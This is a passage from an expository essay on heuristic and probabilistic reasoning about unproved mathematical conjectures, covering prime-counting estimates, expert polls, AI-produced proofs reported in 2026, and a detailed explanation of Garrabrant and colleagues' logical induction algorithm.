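The product of all these factors is about 1.3203. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published the corrected estimate in 1923, long before anyone could test it on this scale.

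| Pairs below | Independent model | Corrected for divisibility | Actual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 162 | 214 | 205 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,247 | 8,248 | 8,169 |
| 100,000,000 | 333,530 | 440,368 | 440,312 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 20,761,135 | 27,411,417 | 27,412,679 |

The corrected estimate of the number of twin primes below 100 million is off by 56. If chance had really decided which pairs were prime, an error of several hundred would have been normal. This doesn't prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, but the estimate grows without limit, and it would be very odd for the count of twin primes to follow it this closely and then stop growing.

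The same method can count against a pattern. Pierre de Fermat believed that every number of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 is prime. The first five (3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537) are, but Euler found that 641 divides the sixth. Every later one up to n = 32 has also turned out to be composite. These numbers grow so fast that their chances of being prime, 1/log N each, add up to a small finite total. Under the uncorrected model, the expected number of primes beyond n = 32 is about one third of a billionth. In 2016, Kent Boklan and John Conway made a more careful estimate of at most one billionth.

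### Random class groups

In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra applied the idea to *class groups*. Ordinary whole numbers factorise into primes in only one way. This is no longer true if we also allow √−5, so that numbers have the form a + b√−5, because 6 is then both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Each suitable negative number under the root gives one such system, called an imaginary quadratic field. Each field has a finite class group, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails.

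Tables of class groups showed regularities that nobody could explain. For example, the size of the group is a multiple of 3 in more than 40% of cases, when one might have guessed a third. Cohen and Lenstra proposed that class groups behave like random groups, where the probability of each group is proportional to 1 divided by its number of symmetries. Their proposal leaves out a part of the class group connected with the prime 2, which older theory already explains. The weighting is natural because a structure with many symmetries can arise in fewer distinct ways when its elements are labelled at random.

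The rule predicts that 3 divides the size of the group in 43.99% of fields, and that 5 divides it in 23.97%. It also predicts that, for every odd prime p, the group has on average exactly 2 elements that give zero when p copies of them are added together. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved this for p = 3 in 1971. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), Google DeepMind proved it for p = 5 in December 2026, and Lean verified the proof. Anyone who needed a credence about the class group of a huge field could have used these percentages for decades before that proof.

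### Making the presumption of independence precise

Both arguments start by assuming that certain things are unrelated, then correct the assumption where someone sees a connection. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu called this the *presumption of independence* in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). If we know no reason to think two quantities X and Y are connected, we estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. They asked whether a machine could handle such arguments in general, as a proof checker handles proofs. Their research group, the Alignment Research Center, hopes to apply this kind of reasoning to neural networks.

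Their hypothetical machine, a *heuristic estimator*, takes a mathematical expression and a list of arguments and returns an estimate of the expression's value. One version works through a calculation step by step, tracking averages and how each pair of quantities varies together. Suppose x is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Its average is 0, so if we treated the two factors in x times x as independent, we would estimate the product's average as 0. Because x is perfectly correlated with itself, the estimator adds a correction of 1 and gets the correct average, 1. More elaborate versions also track connections among three or more quantities, and treat any connection they don't track as zero.

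A heuristic estimate, unlike a proof, may have to change as one learns more. For example, one can estimate how many solutions a³ + b³ = c³ has in positive whole numbers. There are N³ ways to choose three such numbers up to N, and a³ + b³ − c³ takes values of size up to about N³, so the chance that it is 0 is about 1/N³. By this estimate, there should be a few solutions each time N doubles, and infinitely many altogether. Euler showed that there are none, because the equation has an algebraic structure that the estimate leaves out. For fourth and higher powers, the same method gives only finitely many solutions, which is much closer to the truth.

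Nobody has yet found an estimator with all the properties that Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted. In 2024 they and two colleagues proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it estimates Y and then uses the same arguments to estimate the difference between Y and that first estimate, the second estimate should be 0. They also found obstacles to building estimators with zero average error, even for two fairly simple families of problems.

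Neyman's 2025 conjecture builds on Timothy Gowers's informal principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics have a reason. It concerns circuits that reversibly scramble strings of 3n bits. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and a random scrambling would send about 2ⁿ of them to outputs that also end in n zeros. It would be an astonishing coincidence if a circuit sent none of them there. Neyman conjectured that every such circuit has a fairly short explanation that a fast checker can recognise, and that the checker would reject every explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. If this is wrong, some random models fail for no reason that anyone could state briefly, and an agent that relied on them could not hope to find the correction.

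### When the evidence misled

Adding up the chances 1/log n for all n up to x gives roughly the *logarithmic integral*, li(x), which is a close estimate of the number of primes up to x. At 100 million it gives 5,762,209, and the true count is 5,761,455. The estimate is also slightly too high at every other point checked up to 10¹⁹. Many nineteenth-century mathematicians thought it would always be too high.

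Littlewood proved in 1914 that the prime count and its estimate overtake each other infinitely often. The estimate has a steady upward bias of about √x/log x, plus fluctuations whose size relative to that bias can grow like log log log x. This expression goes to infinity, but it is only about 1.3 at 10¹⁹ and 1.9 at 10³¹⁶. Carter Bays and Richard Hudson calculated in 2000 that the primes get ahead somewhere near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, which is far too large to reach by direct counting.

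Franz Mertens made a similar mistake in 1897. His conjecture concerned M(x), the sum of values assigned to the whole numbers from 1 to x. A number's value is 0 if a square greater than 1 divides it. Otherwise, its value is 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Mertens calculated M(x) up to 10,000, saw that it stayed between −√x and √x, and conjectured that it always would. Computers have since confirmed this up to 10¹⁶. But Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that M(x) goes above 1.06√x for some values of x and below −1.009√x for others, though they could not identify a specific one.

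Here a heuristic argument would have been a better guide than the table. If the 1s and −1s were coin tosses, M(x) would be a random walk of x steps, which exceeds any fixed multiple of √x infinitely often, though it may take extremely long to do so. I. J. Good and R. F. Churchhouse made this argument in 1968. The coin-toss model also predicts that M(x) will eventually stay below x to any fixed power above 1/2, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The model therefore supports the Riemann hypothesis and correctly predicts that Mertens's conjecture is false, whereas the numerical evidence supported both.

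Pólya conjectured in 1919 that at least half of the positive integers up to any bound above 1 have an odd number of prime factors. Brian Haselgrove refuted this in 1958, and the smallest bound at which it fails is 906,150,257.

Random models can fail too. Cramér's model predicts that an interval of length (log x)³ just after x contains about (log x)² primes, with a relative error that approaches zero as x grows. In 1943 Atle Selberg showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that almost all such intervals fit this prediction. But Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that no matter how large x gets, some intervals contain more primes than predicted by a fixed percentage, and others contain fewer.

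Maier's argument uses the numbers just after a multiple of Q, such as 5Q + 1, 5Q + 2 and so on, where Q is the product of all the primes up to some z. The number 5Q + j shares with Q exactly the factors that j does, so it can be prime only if j has no prime factor up to z. Over an interval this short, the number of such j differs by a fixed percentage from the estimate made by multiplying the chances of not being divisible by each of these primes. Primes are spread almost evenly over the remaining positions, so intervals just after multiples of Q contain too many or too few primes on average.

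The twin prime estimate holds up because it applies the divisibility correction over a long range, where the correction works. Andrew Granville showed in 1995 that adding the correction to Cramér's model also changes its prediction for the largest gaps between primes, from (log x)² to at least 1.12 times that. Someone who used the original model for both questions could not have told from its success with twin primes that it would fail on the largest gaps.

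### Opinions on record

Checking mathematicians' judgment fairly requires opinions they recorded before they knew the answer. The best-known collection is William Gasarch's polls, which ask computer scientists whether P equals NP, meaning whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In 2002, 61 of 100 respondents thought that P and NP differ and 9 thought they are equal, while most of the others gave no opinion. The share who thought they differ rose to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, when it was 99% among respondents Gasarch counted as experts. Donald Knuth, an eminent computer scientist, has said that he thinks they are equal.

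These percentages are shares of people, so they are weak evidence of how sure anyone is. A poll would come out at 88% whether everyone in the majority was 99.9% sure or 55% sure. The respondents were volunteers who had read the same papers and talked to each other, so they were hardly 100 independent judges. The polls also can't yet be scored for accuracy, because P versus NP was still open in late November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had by then each proved its algebraic counterpart, Leslie Valiant's conjecture from the late 1970s, in the direction most people expected.

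Bets are a little more informative than polls. In *The Music of the Primes* (2003), Marcus du Sautoy describes how Don Zagier, then a sceptic about the Riemann hypothesis, bet Enrico Bombieri two bottles of wine that it was false. Zagier had worked out that the first few million zeros would probably lie on the critical line whether or not the hypothesis was true, but that 300 million of them would be real evidence. When te Riele and colleagues had checked that many, Zagier gave Bombieri the wine. The bet shows only that one credence was above a half and the other below it, but Zagier also decided in advance what evidence would be enough, which the polls do not do.

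Most mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis, and they were right, but opinion was never unanimous. Littlewood wrote in 1962 that he believed it to be false and saw no evidence for it, and Aleksandar Ivić published a list of reasons for doubt in 2003. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the proof checker and its library, certifies that Alpöge's 17 million lines of code prove the correct statement and that several independently written checkers accept them.

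Experts were also right about L = BPL, the claim that tossing coins does not help a program with very little memory. OpenAI proved it in October 2026, and Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that its truth "was never in serious doubt". In the same release, OpenAI settled a dispute by proving the Unique Games Conjecture. Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002 that a certain kind of puzzle is hard to solve even approximately. If he was right, the best known approximation methods for many other problems could not be improved. Doubts grew in 2010, when Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an unexpectedly fast algorithm for these puzzles, and faded somewhat in 2018, when Khot and others proved a weaker version of the conjecture. Aaronson recalls that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz never doubted the conjecture, though many of her colleagues did.

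Two further predictions came true. One was Cohen and Lenstra's for p = 5. The other was a 2009 conjecture that rules out a class of large quantum speed-ups. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) reports its proof. Most researchers had not believed in such speed-ups even before the proof.

But experts also made several bad mistakes. One concerns the time a computer needs to multiply two n-by-n matrices, which grows like n to some power. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" that the best possible power is 2. OpenAI proved in November 2026 that it is 9/4. Aaronson had doubted that it was 2 only because there was no strong argument for it, though he had no strong argument for a larger number either.

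In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that no method can multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps. The October release contains a faster method. It also shows that, for any operation on a quantum computer, there is a table of yes-or-no answers that would let the computer carry out the operation quickly. Aaronson says most people working on the problem expected the opposite.

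Paul Erdős's conjecture about unit distances also failed. He thought that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only very slightly faster than n. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. The conjecture had been open for 80 years, according to De Toffoli and Duede in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

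Predictions about what would be hard to prove were even less accurate. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where the Riemann hypothesis implies there are none. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that no one had imagined this could be proved without proving the whole hypothesis. A proof of the whole hypothesis appeared six weeks later. At a dinner the evening before, someone asked Aaronson whether that proof was still several years away.

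### How far the record can be trusted

The expected answer was right in five of these cases from 2026 (the Riemann hypothesis, Valiant's conjecture, L = BPL, the class groups and the quantum speed-ups) and wrong in four, excluding the Unique Games Conjecture, on which experts disagreed. Someone who gave the expected answer a credence of 95% every time would have had an average squared error of about 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

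Someone found each of these nine cases striking enough to write about, and an overturned belief is more striking than a confirmed one, so the sample doesn't show that confident mathematicians usually do little better than chance. The cases also overlap heavily in subject. Three of the four failures concern how fast a computer could in principle do something. Expectations there often rest on nobody having found a better method, and a new idea can overturn that evidence. Number theorists, by contrast, had support for the Riemann hypothesis from checked cases, analogies and a random model.

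A larger sample, OpenAI's October release, has its own bias. Leech and colleagues report that it covers 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model, and the problems a model can solve may well differ from the rest in how often the expected answer is right. They count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, but this 21% is not the share of conjectures that failed, because a general argument can also refute a conjecture, and a counterexample may settle a question on which nobody had a firm opinion.

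Famous conjectures are a biased sample, because conjectures with small counterexamples or easy proofs are usually settled too quickly to become famous. If a famous conjecture is false, its counterexamples are therefore probably enormous or well hidden, as they were for the Mertens conjecture. A long list of verified cases is thus weaker evidence for a famous conjecture than it would be for one picked at random.

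The Goldbach conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger imagined a paper from about 2100 announcing that the conjecture is true with probability larger than 0.99999. MacFie's point that a single question cannot test a method also applies to this figure.

In the twin prime table, by contrast, each entry in the third column is a sum of small credences, one for each n below the bound, and the fourth column shows how many of those claims were true. Over ten billion numbers, the two totals differ by less than one part in 20,000. Credences from a random model can therefore be extremely well calibrated across a large class of similar questions, even if opinions about single famous ones are not. An agent that makes thousands of forecasts about its own computations, and soon sees how many were right, can check its calibration in a way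 that mathematicians cannot with a single conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis.

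## How does logical induction assign credences to unproved claims?

A reasoner's credences are flawed if someone can keep winning money by betting against them, even if no single bet reveals the flaw. Garrabrant and colleagues built logical induction on this idea. Their reasoner assigns credences to sentences of arithmetic and revises them every day, while programs bet against it. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient program can win an unlimited amount from it while risking only a limited loss.

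"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted in a reasoner that is uncertain about logic, and presents an algorithm that has 12 of them. The algorithm was designed to have only two, being computable and being hard to bet against, and the paper proves that the other ten follow. The algorithm is far too slow to run, and most of its guarantees concern the long run.

### Proofs, prices and traders

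The reasoner works in days and has more computing time each day than the day before. Every day it writes down a finite list of sentences with a credence for each. Writing the credences out separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. Most people know at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they would have to count if the sum had nineteen 1s.

A *deductive process* is a program that outputs a finite set of proved sentences each day and never withdraws any. In the standard example, the set for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner sees these theorems as they appear and tries to predict later ones.

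As in the Dutch book argument, the reasoner's credences are its prices for one-dollar tickets. Anyone may buy tickets from the reasoner or sell them to it at the current day's prices.

A *trader* is a program that places such bets. For each day it produces a strategy, a formula that turns the prices up to and including that day's into orders to buy or sell. Traders have to be efficient, meaning that the time they take to write the strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this limit mainly for convenience. A stricter limit would allow logical inductors that run faster but learn fewer patterns.

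A trader can make money without estimating which sentences are true. For example, it could buy the cheaper of the sentences A and "not not A" and sell the more expensive one, making a profit whenever their prices differed.

A trader's orders must also change continuously as prices change. The reasoner sets its prices by working out how the traders would respond to them, and without this rule there might be no suitable prices. For example, a trader that buys one ticket at any price below 50 cents and sells one at any price from 50 cents up trades at every price. If its order instead falls smoothly from buying one ticket to selling one as the price rises, there must be a price at which it does neither.

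### When a trader beats the reasoner

Tickets on independent sentences never pay out, and other tickets may take a very long time to do so. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every world that the deductive process has not yet ruled out. A world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to all sentences that follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". The process rules out a world when it proves a sentence that is false in that world.

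Some of these worlds are absurd, such as one in which a remote digit of pi is both even and odd. That world counts until the deductive process outputs something that excludes it. Hacking's personally possible worlds could be absurd in the same way, but in logical induction a program can check by truth table which combinations of sentences are still open, so it is clear when one has been ruled out.

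A trader *exploits* the reasoner if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not. Gains and losses are measured by the total value of the trader's cash and tickets, on every day and in every world still in play on that day. Suppose the reasoner's credence in 1 + 1 = 2 stays at 0.5 forever, and a trader buys one ticket on that claim every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader could have lost at most $4.50 before then, in worlds where 1 + 1 is not 2. From day 10 it gains 50 cents a day in every remaining world, so it exploits the reasoner.

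A trader can also exploit the reasoner with tickets that never pay out. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten tickets on A at 20 cents and ten on B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process outputs "A or B", the tickets are worth at least $10 in every remaining world. If the reasoner keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat this without limit.

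A sequence of credences satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits the sequence. This is much weaker than de Finetti's requirement, because it excludes only losses that an efficient strategy can keep causing without limit. The bookie who has calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi can still win 89 cents from a logical inductor that hasn't.

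### A market with two traders

Suppose only two traders are interested in a sentence. At price x, the first buys 10(0.7 − x) tickets and the second buys 5(0.4 − x), where a negative number means selling. The first trader buys below 70 cents, and the second below 40 cents.

| Price | First trader | Second trader | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | buys 3 | does nothing | buy 3 |
| 0.50 | buys 2 | sells 0.5 | buy 1.5 |
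| 0.60 | buys 1 | sells 1 | cancel out |
| 0.70 | does nothing | sells 1.5 | sell 1.5 |

At 50 cents the reasoner would have to supply 1.5 tickets itself, and it would lose 75 cents if the sentence turned out true. At 60 cents the orders cancel, so the reasoner only passes a ticket from one trader to the other and risks nothing. It therefore adopts 0.60 as its credence. This is the average of the traders' thresholds, with twice as much weight on the first because that trader responds twice as strongly to the price.

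If a proof of the sentence appears, the first trader receives $1 for a ticket that cost 60 cents and gains 40 cents. The second trader received 60 cents and must pay out $1, so it loses 40 cents. If a refutation appears, the first trader loses its 60 cents and the second keeps them.

These gains and losses affect later prices. Suppose the second trader started with $1 and has already lost 80 cents on other sentences. Selling a ticket at 60 cents could cost it another 40 cents, but it has only 20 cents left, so it can sell only half a ticket. The first trader would still buy a whole ticket at that price, so the price has to rise. The two orders now balance at about 0.64, where the traders exchange 0.56 of a ticket. The credence has moved towards the estimate of the trader that has lost less.

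### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm does the same with every efficient trader and many sentences at once. It has three parts, called MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

*MarketMaker* takes one trader's strategy and finds prices at which that trader gains almost nothing. To show that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule for adjusting prices. The rule adds to each price the number of tickets the trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, then raises any negative result to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. A list of prices for m sentences is a point in an m-dimensional cube, and the rule maps this cube into itself. The rule is continuous because the trader's orders are, so Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged.

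At that point, the trader wants to buy a ticket only if its price is $1, and to sell one only if its price is $0. The trader can't profit from either trade in any world, because a ticket bought for $1 pays at most $1 and a ticket sold for $0 brings in no money.

Brouwer's theorem proves that the point exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. Applying the rule repeatedly may not reach the point. In the market with two traders, the rule leaves 0.60 unchanged, but if we start at 0.50, the price jumps to 1 and then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. MarketMaker therefore tries all possible lists of fractions as prices until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, the trader can never gain more than $1 in total.

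*Budgeter* limits what a trader can lose. Given a budget of b dollars, it calculates how much the trader has left in each remaining world. If the next trade could lose more than that in any of them, Budgeter scales the trade down, as in the example of the second trader with 20 cents left. It doesn't change the trades of a trader whose losses would have stayed below b without it. A trader can also stake its winnings.

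*TradingFirm* combines all efficient traders into one. No general test can determine whether a program is efficient, so TradingFirm pairs every program with every possible time limit of the allowed kind and stops the program when its time runs out. The resulting list contains exactly the efficient traders. The kth trader on the list starts on day k. TradingFirm runs copies of it with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and multiplies the trades of the copy with budget b by 1/2^(k+b). With these weights, the copies of all the traders can lose at most $2 in total.

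On each day, the algorithm gives TradingFirm's combined strategy to MarketMaker and adopts the resulting prices as its credences. If some efficient trader could exploit these credences, one of its copies would make unlimited gains. TradingFirm would receive a fixed fraction of those gains and lose at most $2 on everything else, so its own gains would also be unlimited. But MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's gains below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the credences.

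The same reasoning bounds each trader's gains. TradingFirm gains at most $1 overall and loses at most $2 on the other copies, so the kth trader with budget b can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the tenth trader on the list with a budget of $5, this is $98,304.

### Why credences settle down

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's credence in each sentence converges to a limit. Like most of their proofs, this one describes a trader that would exploit the inductor if the claim were false.

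Suppose the credence in some sentence fell below 0.4 infinitely often and rose above 0.6 infinitely often. A trader could buy a ticket whenever the price was low and sell it when the price was high. To keep its orders continuous, it could start buying when the price falls to 0.45 and finish by 0.40, then start selling at 0.55 and finish by 0.60. It would make at least 10 cents per complete cycle.

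The trader also has to limit its possible losses. If it bought a ticket every day the price was low, it might buy 10 before the price recovered, then 100 the next time, then 1,000. It would profit every time, but its possible losses would have no limit, so it would not count as exploiting the reasoner. The trader in the proof therefore never holds more than one ticket. It can lose at most 45 cents, and its profits grow without limit. Since no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor in this way, the credence must converge.

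The limiting credences are coherent. If the credence in a theorem settled at 0.9, for example, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a ticket every day at a profit of 10 cents. Demski's 2012 method also has a coherent limit, so the results about a logical inductor's credences before proofs are available are more important.

### Believing theorems before their proofs appear

These results concern *efficiently computable sequences*, which are lists of sentences where a program can write down the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. The sentences may still be extremely hard to prove. If every sentence on such a list is a theorem, a logical inductor's credence in the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows.

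For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes much longer on each input than on the one before, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the outputs are limited to these for all inputs at once. The claim "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write for any n, and running the program on n still proves it. A logical inductor therefore comes to assign high credence to the nth claim by day n, even if the run that proves it takes until day 10ⁿ.

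If the reasoner did not learn to assign high credence by day n to the nth claim in a sequence of provable claims, a trader could wait for a day n when the nth claim cost less than 95 cents, buy a ticket, wait for the proof, and repeat. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust new ones that he was still far from being able to prove.

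A logical inductor can learn to judge the sentences on a list faster than one per day. The even-numbered sentences form an efficiently computable sequence, and so do the odd-numbered ones. The inductor learns both sequences, so it eventually judges two sentences from the original list each day. The same argument works for any polynomial speed. Once the inductor has learned such a pattern, its credences in the later sentences also stay close to 1.

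The planning agent could use this theorem if it ran many searches. If it had an efficiently computable list of searches that all succeed, its credence that the next one will succeed would approach 1. Related results cover programs that never halt. But the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular search, because the credences only have to be close to 1 from some day onwards, and that day may be long after the agent has to act.

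*Math for AI safety* suggests logical induction for an agent that can read another program's source code and has to judge whether that program will cooperate before finding a proof either way. The theorems about logical induction are relevant if the agent meets an endless series of such programs, but they don't limit its error about the first one.

### Remote digits of pi

Most lists contain both true and false claims, and often no efficient method can tell them apart. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the nth claim is that digit number Ack(n, n) of pi is a 7. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) is already far too large to write out. A program can write down each claim quickly, because it needs only the function's definition and n, but calculating the digit soon becomes infeasible as n grows.

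*Logical Induction* calls a list of claims *pseudorandom* with frequency p if the share of true claims tends to p on the whole list and on every infinite part of it that an efficient rule can pick out. The rule may depend on the reasoner's own credences, but only continuously. On such a list, a logical inductor's credence in the nth claim on day n approaches p. For example, the nth claim might be that a particular digit of pi, too far out to compute by day n, is a 7. If this list is pseudorandom with frequency 10%, which nobody has proved, the inductor's credence approaches 10%.

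The proof again uses a trader. If the price fell below 8 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy on those days. An efficient rule picks out the part of the list it buys from, so about a tenth of its tickets would pay $1. The trader would make an average profit of at least 2 cents a ticket and would exploit the reasoner.

This fills the gap that Hacking's rule left, because a logical inductor can assign 99% credence to each remote digit being a 9 only for a limited time. It also assigns 10% once no efficient trader can do better, without anyone specifying that the digits look random.

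The guarantee is weaker for rare events. It ensures only that the difference between the credence and the right frequency goes to 0. If the right frequency also shrinks towards 0, a credence of half that frequency still meets the guarantee.

### Calibration

A reasoner is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims it gives a credence of 80% are true, and likewise for other credences. Suppose every claim on an efficiently computable list can be proved or disproved in Peano arithmetic, and a logical inductor gives infinitely many of them credences near 80%. If the share of true claims among those given credences near 80% tends to a limit, the limit is about 80%.

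The share of claims that are true may not have a limit. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list that comes in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 claims and so on. Each block repeats a single claim, that a certain remote digit of pi is even, and the digit changes from block to block. A reasoner that cannot predict the digits should have a credence of 50% in each claim. But the tenth block contains a billion claims, which is about 90% of the list so far. If its digit is even, the reasoner has given 50% to a billion true claims, and if the next block's digit is odd, it then gives 50% to ten billion false ones. The reasoner looks badly calibrated most of the time, although its credences were as good as they could be.

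On lists like this one, the theorem guarantees only that the average error keeps returning close to 0. But if a program can determine whether each claim is true before the reasoner has to judge the next one, a stronger result guarantees that the average error converges to 0. An agent that forecasts thousands of short computations gets this kind of feedback.

### Relations between unsettled claims

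A logical inductor also learns how claims constrain each other before it learns which of them are true. For example, if a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, then for each input exactly one of the claims "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" is true. Even if the inductor can't yet tell which, the sum of its three credences for input n on day n approaches 1 as n grows.

If the credences in a set of claims, exactly one of which must be true, did not converge to a total of 1, a trader could make one Dutch book after another. It would sell a ticket on each claim whenever the total was above 1 by some fixed amount, and buy a ticket on each whenever the total was below 1 by that amount.

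Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any linear relation that a program can write down efficiently. If exactly three claims in each group of seven are true, the sum of the seven credences approaches 3. If one claim always implies another, the credence in the first exceeds the credence in the second by at most an error that shrinks to 0. The individual credences can still change, but if evidence lowers the credence in one of the seven claims, the total credence in the other six has to rise.

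Unlike Hacking's rule, this theorem gives some guidance about implications that the reasoner merely suspects, though again only for long lists. The reasoner begins to respect an implication because it has held in earlier cases, often long before anyone proves that it holds in the current case.

### Independent sentences

A logical inductor's credence in an independent sentence converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. If the credence went to 0, a trader with $1 could buy one ticket when the price fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 but would own more and more tickets. Because nobody can refute the sentence, it is always true in some remaining world, and the tickets' value in such worlds would grow without limit.

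A more complicated sentence can have a limiting credence closer to 0 or 1. If the shortest program that prints the sentence is k bits long, the limiting credence is at least C/2ᵏ and at most 1 − C/2ᵏ, where C is a positive number that is the same for all sentences. If the axioms of standard set theory are consistent, a logical inductor that starts with pure logic gives positive credence to all of them being true together, even though there are infinitely many.

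An agent can adopt new axioms by conditioning on them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the resulting credences form a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. The result is surprising because early credences may be very rough. In their example, a reasoner on day 17 has a credence of 0.12 in "A and B" but only 0.01 in B, so the usual formula, which divides the first by the second, would give A a probability of 1,200% given B. Their definition of conditional credence caps such results at 100%.

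A logical inductor does not satisfy the Gaifman condition, because in the limit its credences in independent sentences stay strictly between 0 and 1. On a particular day, however, it may assign credence 0 to a sentence that nobody has refuted, as long as it eventually corrects this.

### No guarantee by any particular day

A logical inductor would still satisfy the logical induction criterion if someone set all its credences on day 23 to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the same is true of changes on any finite number of days, because traders can win only a finite amount on those days. A reasoner that gave every sentence a credence of 0 for the first trillion days could therefore be a logical inductor. An agent with a deadline can't use the criterion to judge how good its credences are on that day.

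No program can calculate, in general, when the credences become reliable. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin of error, and name a day after which the reasoner's credence stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then test whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One would look for a proof. The other would try smaller and smaller margins and, after the day named for each, look for a day on which the credence was outside that margin.

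If the sentence is a theorem, only the first search can succeed. If it is not, its limiting credence is below 1, so the second search will succeed. Together, the two searches would decide whether any given sentence is a theorem of Peano arithmetic, which no program can do.

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm does more than meet the criterion, because it also limits how much each trader can win. But a trader can take a very long time to win that much, and the reasoner may keep making the same mistake in the meantime. Suppose the proof of the nth sentence on a list appears on day 10ⁿ, and a trader with no open bets stakes all its money on the nth sentence on day n. It bets on the first sentence on day 1 and gets its money back on day 10. It then bets on the tenth sentence, whose proof appears on day ten billion. Its third bet stays open until day 10 to the power ten billion. Cleverer traders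 can spread their money over more bets, but they also have to wait for proofs.

Useful traders may also join very late. If TradingFirm lists programs from shortest to longest, a program of 100 bits can have about 10³⁰ others ahead of it. It would then start trading no earlier than day 10³⁰, and its weight would be tiny.

Each day's calculation is also enormous. If MarketMaker tried only whole-cent prices for 100 sentences, it would have to search about 10²⁰⁰ combinations, and it might have to check up to 2¹⁰⁰ worlds for each one. There is also no way to direct this effort towards a single question, such as whether the agent's search will succeed. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that another program could manage the computing time and use a partly trained logical inductor to estimate which facts are likely to be relevant, but they call this speculative.

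### The comparison with Solomonoff induction

Garrabrant and colleagues reply that they never meant logical inductors for practical use, and that the right comparison is Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations. It starts by giving simpler hypotheses more weight, then shifts weight to those that predict well. No computer can run it, but its basic method of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones is now common in statistics and machine learning.

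Logical induction uses a method similar to Solomonoff's, but its experts, called traders, can be much more limited. Each of Solomonoff's hypotheses has to predict all the observations, whereas a trader can improve the reasoner's credences even if it bets only that two particular prices should be equal.

In one respect, logical induction also includes Solomonoff's theory. Garrabrant and colleagues represent a sequence of observations with sentences that the axioms don't mention. In the limit, a logical inductor gives every finite sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives it. They also suggest combining empirical and logical learning, with some sentences describing the pixels of a webcam image and others describing arithmetic. The planning agent would need something like this because it has to consider both power cuts and the behaviour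 of its code.

The comparison with Solomonoff induction is a fair defence against the charge of slowness, and logical induction has the advantage of being computable in principle. But Solomonoff's predictor receives the next observation right after each prediction, so it can learn from its mistakes quickly, whereas the proof that would correct a logical inductor may take an extremely long time to arrive. This delay is part of the problem of reasoning about long computations, and a faster computer would not remove it.

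The algorithm is also hard to interpret. Garrabrant and colleagues concede in their 2017 paper that the way it updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". Its credence in a conjecture is the price at which the orders of a huge number of traders cancel out, and it comes without reasons of the kind that Pólya described, such as a surprising consequence that turned out to be true.

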